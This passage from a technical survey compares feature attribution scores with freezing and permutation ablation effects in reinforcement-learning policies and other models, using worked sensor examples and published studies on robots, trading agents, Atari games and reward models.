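Compared with marginal replacement, ½γρx of the attribution moves from the effect to its cause. The policy's weights and its response to freezing or permuting x stay the same.

Remman and colleagues found this pattern at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances. While the arm was pulling, the distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP credit for three of the four outputs. At the moment of grasping, the lever's angle had the lowest Causal SHAP scores overall, which they call "curious" because grasping the lever requires information about where it is. They suggest that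 Causal SHAP had passed some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order.

The researchers argue that the causal scores agree better with human intuition, since the policy controls the joints directly. This agreement is weak evidence about what the policy relies on. The list of links favours the joint angles, and it includes a link the researchers doubt, from the joint angles to the gripper opening, because the program couldn't leave it out. Freezing the distances and then the joint angles would show which affects the movements more.

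The gripper opens if its output is zero or more and closes if the output is negative. An input can therefore have a large score for this output without ever changing what the gripper does.

### Near-zero scores for price

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) uses integrated gradients to test whether trading agents respond to price. Two agents each sell 100 units of an asset over ten periods. Each agent's sales push the price down, which raises the other's costs. The paper examines whether the agents learn to sell more gradually, which would save both money, or stay close to the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own schedule.

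Each agent used a form of deep Q-learning with the price, its remaining units and the time as inputs. Koulouris and Campajola attributed the estimated value of the agent's preferred trade to these inputs. Their baseline was the starting price, the full 100 units and time zero, and they kept the trade fixed along the line from the baseline to each input. They computed the scores on a grid of prices, holdings and times, then averaged the absolute values.

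In the run they show, the score for price fell close to zero early in training, while holdings and time received nearly all the credit. They conclude that the network learned a selling schedule that hardly depends on price.

The score supports this conclusion more firmly for the value estimate than for the trades. Suppose selling now is worth 100 + 0.1p and waiting is worth 100 − 0.1p, where p is the price's distance from its starting level. The agent sells when p is positive and waits when it is negative, so price determines every decision. But the score for price is 0.1 times the size of p, which would look negligible beside a score of 50 for the remaining units. Setting the price input to its starting level and counting how many trades change would test the decisions directly.

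The price also adds little information. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements almost to zero, so the price depended almost entirely on how much both agents had sold. Over an episode, it fell from 10 to about 9.8. If the agents sell at the same rate, each can work out the price from its own remaining units. A near-zero score for the price may therefore mean that the network got the same information from another input. The grid doesn't preserve this link between price and holdings, so it also includes combinations that the agents would never encounter.

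The researchers then changed the network to give price more influence and trained new agents. In the run they show, price had a substantial score, but most of the ten trained pairs still ended up near the Nash equilibrium. An input can evidently gain influence over the value estimate without improving the return.

Results changed more when the agents also received earlier prices and their own earlier trades. In many pairs, both agents then had lower costs than at the equilibrium, and Koulouris and Campajola attribute this to memory. But these agents also had a different network structure, so the extra inputs may not be the only cause. Training the same structure with the history hidden would separate the two explanations, and freezing the history in the trained agents would show whether their trades depend on it.

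## Checking attribution scores against ablation effects

An experimenter can check any attribution score, such as the trading agents' near-zero score for price, by freezing or permuting the input it scores. The score and the test must use the same inputs, output and states.

### Running the comparison

1. Choose the input groups before computing any results, and use the same groups for the scores and the test.
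2. Choose one output, such as the thrust along one axis or the probability of braking. Scores that explain single actions should face a test that measures single actions, and scores that explain return should face a closed-loop test.
3. Record normal episodes and divide them into two sets. Take all constants, donors and background data from one set, and keep the other set for the results.
4. Compute the scores on the held-out episodes. At each step, add up the signed scores within each group, or treat the group as one player if the scores are Shapley values. Then average the squared group scores over all steps.
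5. Freeze each group on the same steps and measure the mean squared change in the output.
6. Compare the ranks of the groups, the signs at individual steps, and the sizes.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with permuted groups.

To compare the signs, the experimenter can count how often freezing a group with a positive score lowers the output. If the group is permuted instead, the experimenter can use the average change in output over many donors.

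In the linear policy, when attribution scores use the mean input as the baseline, their mean square equals the freezing effect and is half the permutation effect. If another policy gives very different ratios, it probably combines its inputs nonlinearly.

### How much agreement means

A rank correlation over only five groups is weak evidence that attribution scores agree with ablation effects. Of the 120 possible orders of five groups, 27 have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with any given order. A score unrelated to the ablation effects would therefore reach 0.5 in 22.5% of comparisons. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so swapping two neighbouring groups in a perfect ranking lowers it to 0.9 whether their effects differ by 1% or by a factor of 100.

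Testing combinations of groups can reveal combined effects that single-group tests miss. Five groups form 31 sets, counting single groups and the full set. For each set, the experimenter can add up the signed scores and compare the total with the signed change from replacing all the groups in that set together. The 31 comparisons aren't independent, because the sets overlap.

An attribution score has an advantage if it replaces inputs the same way the ablation test does. Suppose a policy computes a = v + s, where v is a voltage with mean 20 and standard deviation 0.1, and s is an unrelated speed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives mean squares.

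| Input | Integrated gradients, baseline zero | Freeze at zero | Permute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage v | 400.01 | 400.01 | 0.02 |
| Speed s | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores match the freezing test exactly but rank the inputs in the opposite order from the permutation test. The match comes mostly from using zero in both the scores and the freezing test, so an experimenter who ran only the freezing test might overestimate the scores' accuracy. Kim and Park's closed-loop ranking of robot inputs had a similar advantage.

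### A robot with two obstacle sensors

Suppose a robot turns if either of two obstacle sensors, x₁ and x₂, reads 1. The sensors always give the same reading, and half the time it is 1.

| Replacement | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|
| Freeze x₁ at 0 | 0% |
| Freeze x₁ at 1 | 50% |
| Permute x₁ | 25% |
| Freeze both at 0 | 50% |

Freezing x₁ at 0 changes nothing because x₂ still detects every obstacle. This correctly predicts what happens if the x₁ sensor goes dead while the x₂ sensor works. But the policy still uses x₁, since an x₁ sensor stuck at 1 would make the robot turn all the time.

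Permuting x₁ has no effect when there is an obstacle, because x₂ still makes the robot turn. When the way is clear, the donor's value is 1 half the time and makes the robot turn. The flip rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which measures how often false alarms from x₁ would change the decision. Freezing both sensors at 0 stops the robot from ever turning, so the 50% flip rate measures its reliance on the pair.

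When both sensors read 1, Shapley values can be computed with a baseline of 0. Whichever sensor is restored to its real value first changes the output from "don't turn" to "turn", and restoring the other changes nothing. Each sensor comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. These values correctly divide the credit for the turn, but they don't predict the effect of removing either sensor alone.

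When both sensors read 0, they equal the baseline and their Shapley values are zero, but these are the only moments when permuting x₁ can flip the decision. Averaged over all moments, the two Shapley values add up to 0.5, which matches the effect of freezing both sensors at 0.

### Cancelling signs, saturation and interactions

An input's signed scores can cancel over many states, as they do in the linear policy, even if the policy relies on that input. Ablation effects can cancel too. If freezing an input raises the return by 5 in half the episodes and lowers it by 5 in the rest, the average effect is zero.

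Saturation means an output has stopped responding to further changes in an input. A smooth version of the two-sensor rule is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which gives 1 if either sensor reads 1 and 0 if both read 0. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is zero when both sensors read 1, so a gradient score would give neither sensor any credit for the turn. Integrated gradients give each sensor one half, because they include gradients at points between the baseline and the current input.

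The return can also saturate. If freezing any one of several inputs makes a robot fall immediately, freezing each one reduces the return by about the same amount, even if the effects on the actions are very different.

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The next table compares the robot that turns if either sensor reads 1 with one that turns only if both do. In each case, both sensors read 1 and the baseline is 0. The numbers are the loss in output.

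| Rule | Freeze x₁ | Freeze x₂ | Freeze both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn if either reads 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turn only if both read 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for a robot that works with either sensor alone and for one that needs both. Subtracting the performance drops from removing each sensor separately from the drop when both are removed distinguishes the two robots. The result is +1 for the first robot and −1 for the second.

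### Moving objects in Atari games

Many researchers have drawn conclusions about game-playing agents from saliency maps, which shade each part of the screen according to its attribution score. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

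The team then tested three claims of this kind on reinforcement-learning agents. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state experimenters can edit directly. They computed three kinds of map, based on gradients, the effect of blurring a small region, and the effect of masking a whole object.

One claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The claim is based on saliency maps in which a tunnel, or gap in the bricks, often becomes salient once it has opened. If the agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The high saliency evidently depended on the tunnel's position.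 However, the experiment measured only the saliency maps, so it doesn't establish whether the agent aims at tunnels.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The team changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
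- They set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the displayed score stayed close to normal. The agent did depend on the displayed score, so the maps correctly marked it, but they did not show which changes would do the most harm.

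For maps made by masking objects, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes only one of the four as significant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three. Neither account of significance deserves much weight, because successive steps of a game resemble each other and so aren't independent samples. The analysis also set saliency to zero after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

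The last claim was that close enemies are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. In saliency maps made by blurring, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the team changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies with distance in normal play may have produced the original pattern. The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, since the test compared distance with saliency and not with the agent's moves.

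Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a numerical check that doesn't require editing the games. For each part of the screen, they find the action with the highest score. The parts near the player then vote, and the researchers count how often the winning action is the one the agent took. Scores from perturbing the input matched the agent's actions better than the alternatives did. This check measures whether the action can be guessed from the scores, which is a weaker test than measuring what happens when an input changes. It also depends on which parts the researchers count as near.

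### Shapley values and frozen inputs in six control tasks

*Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compares Shapley values with the loss of return from freezing an input. It uses policies trained on six simulated tasks. One policy lands a spacecraft on the Moon, and the others make robots of various shapes move forward as fast as possible.

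The researchers used KernelSHAP to score each input's contribution to each action in 1,000 observations. They averaged the absolute scores, divided each average by the action's standard deviation, and averaged the results over the actions. Then they froze one input at a time at its mean and ran 100 episodes.

| Task | Inputs | Normal return | Correlation of score with return after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
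| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 |

An accurate score should correlate negatively with return, because freezing a more important input should leave a lower return. Five of the six tasks show a clear negative correlation. The strongest correlations are also uncertain, because they come from the tasks with the fewest inputs. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the lunar lander runs from about −0.97 to −0.30.

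For the one-legged Hopper, freezing any one of the 11 inputs removed most of the return. The losses were all similar, so the attribution scores had little variation to predict. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new Hopper policies with one input missing from the start. In eight of the 11 cases the new policy earned a return of about 3,000 or more, so each of those eight inputs was mostly unnecessary for the task, even though the original policy relied on it.

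The scores measured each input's influence on the policy's actions, while the test measured the effect on return, and this difference accounts for some of the worst mismatches. In every episode the researchers watched where freezing a low-scoring input caused a large loss, the robot had fallen over or entered a state that ended the episode. A small error in the action can cause a fall, as it did for the robot on the sloping path. The correlation between scores and losses was strongest for the Swimmer, which can't fall.

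With the angle of its front tip frozen, the Swimmer either swam very well or stopped completely, so its average return described neither kind of episode. The researchers explain that the policy still received the tip's turning speed, but this speed is zero at both ends of each stroke, so it could not indicate which side the tip was on.

In the Swimmer, the tip's sideways velocity had a large positive score for one joint early in the stroke and a large negative score later, as the joint's movement reversed.

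Freezing inputs one at a time is a limited test. When the researchers froze several together, even inputs that had little effect separately often caused a complete breakdown.

They suggested explaining the return itself in future work, which SVERL's outcome scores already did for small problems. *BXRL* (2026) replaces return with any number that measures a behaviour. An experimenter could use this to divide a Hopper policy's rate of falling among its inputs. The exact calculation is practical only for about 20 inputs or fewer, which rules it out for the Ant. Kim and Park's closed-loop ranking worked for imitation-trained robot policies, which also supports explaining outcomes instead of single actions.

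### Results from other kinds of model

Three studies from 2026 compare scores with interventions, or separate effects with joint ones, in models that aren't policies.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two reward models, which rate language models' answers during training. Each rating is an exact sum of contributions from the model's 64 main components and a few fixed terms, so each component's contribution is a natural attribution score. To measure ablation effects, Nadaf replaced a component's output for a good answer with its output for a worse answer and recorded the change in the rating. The table gives the rank correlations between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects.

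| Type of answer pair | Skywork model | ArmoRM model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the values could change a lot with another pair. But none of the six shows more than weak agreement. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three components with the highest attribution scores were in the last three layers, while the components with the largest ablation effects were in the first two layers.

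Nadaf suggests that the late components have little effect because others compensate for them. Compensation can't easily explain the last component's small effect, since only a rescaling step and the final sum come after it. If the ranking used contributions to one answer, a component that adds the same amount to both answers' ratings would also have a high score and no effect. Part of the disagreement between scores and effects might then come from comparing a score without a baseline to a test with one.

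Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small neural network to judge whether a film review was positive from 116 features inside GPT-2-small. Using that network, they scored the features in three ways: Shapley values, integrated gradients, and gradients multiplied by the distance from a baseline. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2-small and measured how much more strongly GPT-2-small preferred "wonderful" to "awful" as the next word.

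The three kinds of score had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative. Attribution methods can agree with each other and still predict the effects of an intervention badly. The scores explained the small network, but the effects were measured in the language model, so even perfect scores for the small network could have failed to predict those effects.

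Among features active in a given sentence, Shapley values for that sentence predicted the direction of ablation effects better than signed averages over many sentences did, but the averages predicted the size better. A comparison of signs for a policy should therefore use scores from individual states.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 known changes to sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features that had changed. A result of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shapley values reached 0.79 when the researchers inserted an emotional phrase but only 0.52 when they deleted an emotional word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that the result for deletions is lower because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a deletion returns features to values near the baseline, where scores are close to zero, as they are for the two obstacle sensors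 when both read 0.

In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of permuting input groups together in supervised models that rank images for Pinterest users. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks an image the user engaged with above one the user ignored. They selected 189 input groups that had not lowered the AUC for close-up views, one kind of engagement, when permuted separately. The separate changes added up to a gain of 6.55%, but permuting all the groups together raised AUC by only 3.08%. The gain was largest, at 3.90%, with 64 groups permuted.

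Some of this shortfall may come from the selection, which favours groups whose shuffles happened to give good results. But the team also added the groups in 20 different orders, balanced so that early and late groups had similar individual effects. The average gain from adding a group still fell from 0.033% early in the order to 0.003% near the end, so interactions between groups must account for much of the shortfall.

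For click predictions, the separate changes in AUC for the same 189 groups added up to a loss of 10.7%, but permuting the groups together produced a gain of 2.0%. Adding up the separate effects of a policy's inputs could likewise mislead an engineer about whether permuting them together would help or hurt performance.

Arun and colleagues also found that one shuffle of 150,000 rows reproduced the ranking from a much larger sample better than ten shuffles of 15,000 rows. For a policy, this suggests using computing time to run more episodes before drawing more donors for each one.

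### When the ablation may be at fault

An attribution score may be right even when it disagrees with the ablation effect. Freezing or permuting inputs often creates states that can't occur, and Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to such states can't be interpreted. They also see little practical value in giving unused inputs a score of exactly zero, because trained networks tend to use every input to some degree.

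The degree of reliance can matter a great deal, though. With two identical speed sensors, x and z, the policies a = x and a = 10x − 9z both use x, but a fault in that sensor would be far more serious for the second policy. The same objection applies to KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and saliency maps made by blurring or masking, since all can use inputs that never occur. An experimenter can't defend a score by rejecting impossible inputs if the score also depends on them.

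Attribution scores and ablation effects can also disagree when every input is realistic. In the robot with two obstacle sensors, conditional replacement of x₁ always returns its true value, so it flips no decisions. Shapley values with conditional replacement still give each sensor 0.25 when both read 1. The results differ because a Shapley value also counts the orders that restore x₁ before x₂, while the ablation test always leaves x₂ in place.

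The objection is stronger for the Hopper. A joint angle frozen at its mean while the robot hops contradicts the other readings, and the policy may react more to the contradiction than to the missing information. The good results after retraining fit this explanation, although they could also mean that new policies learn to use the remaining inputs better. A stuck sensor would also produce this contradiction, so a low attribution score would give false reassurance to an engineer worried about that fault.

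To find out whether impossible inputs cause a disagreement between scores and effects, the experimenter can repeat the test with conditional replacement and see whether the two then agree. The experimenter can also sort the altered observations by how much they differ from recorded ones, and compare scores with effects separately for ordinary and unusual observations. If the disagreement is just as large on ordinary observations, impossible inputs are unlikely to be the main reason. Nadaf's software does something similar for reward models by flagging replacements that take a component far outside its normal range.
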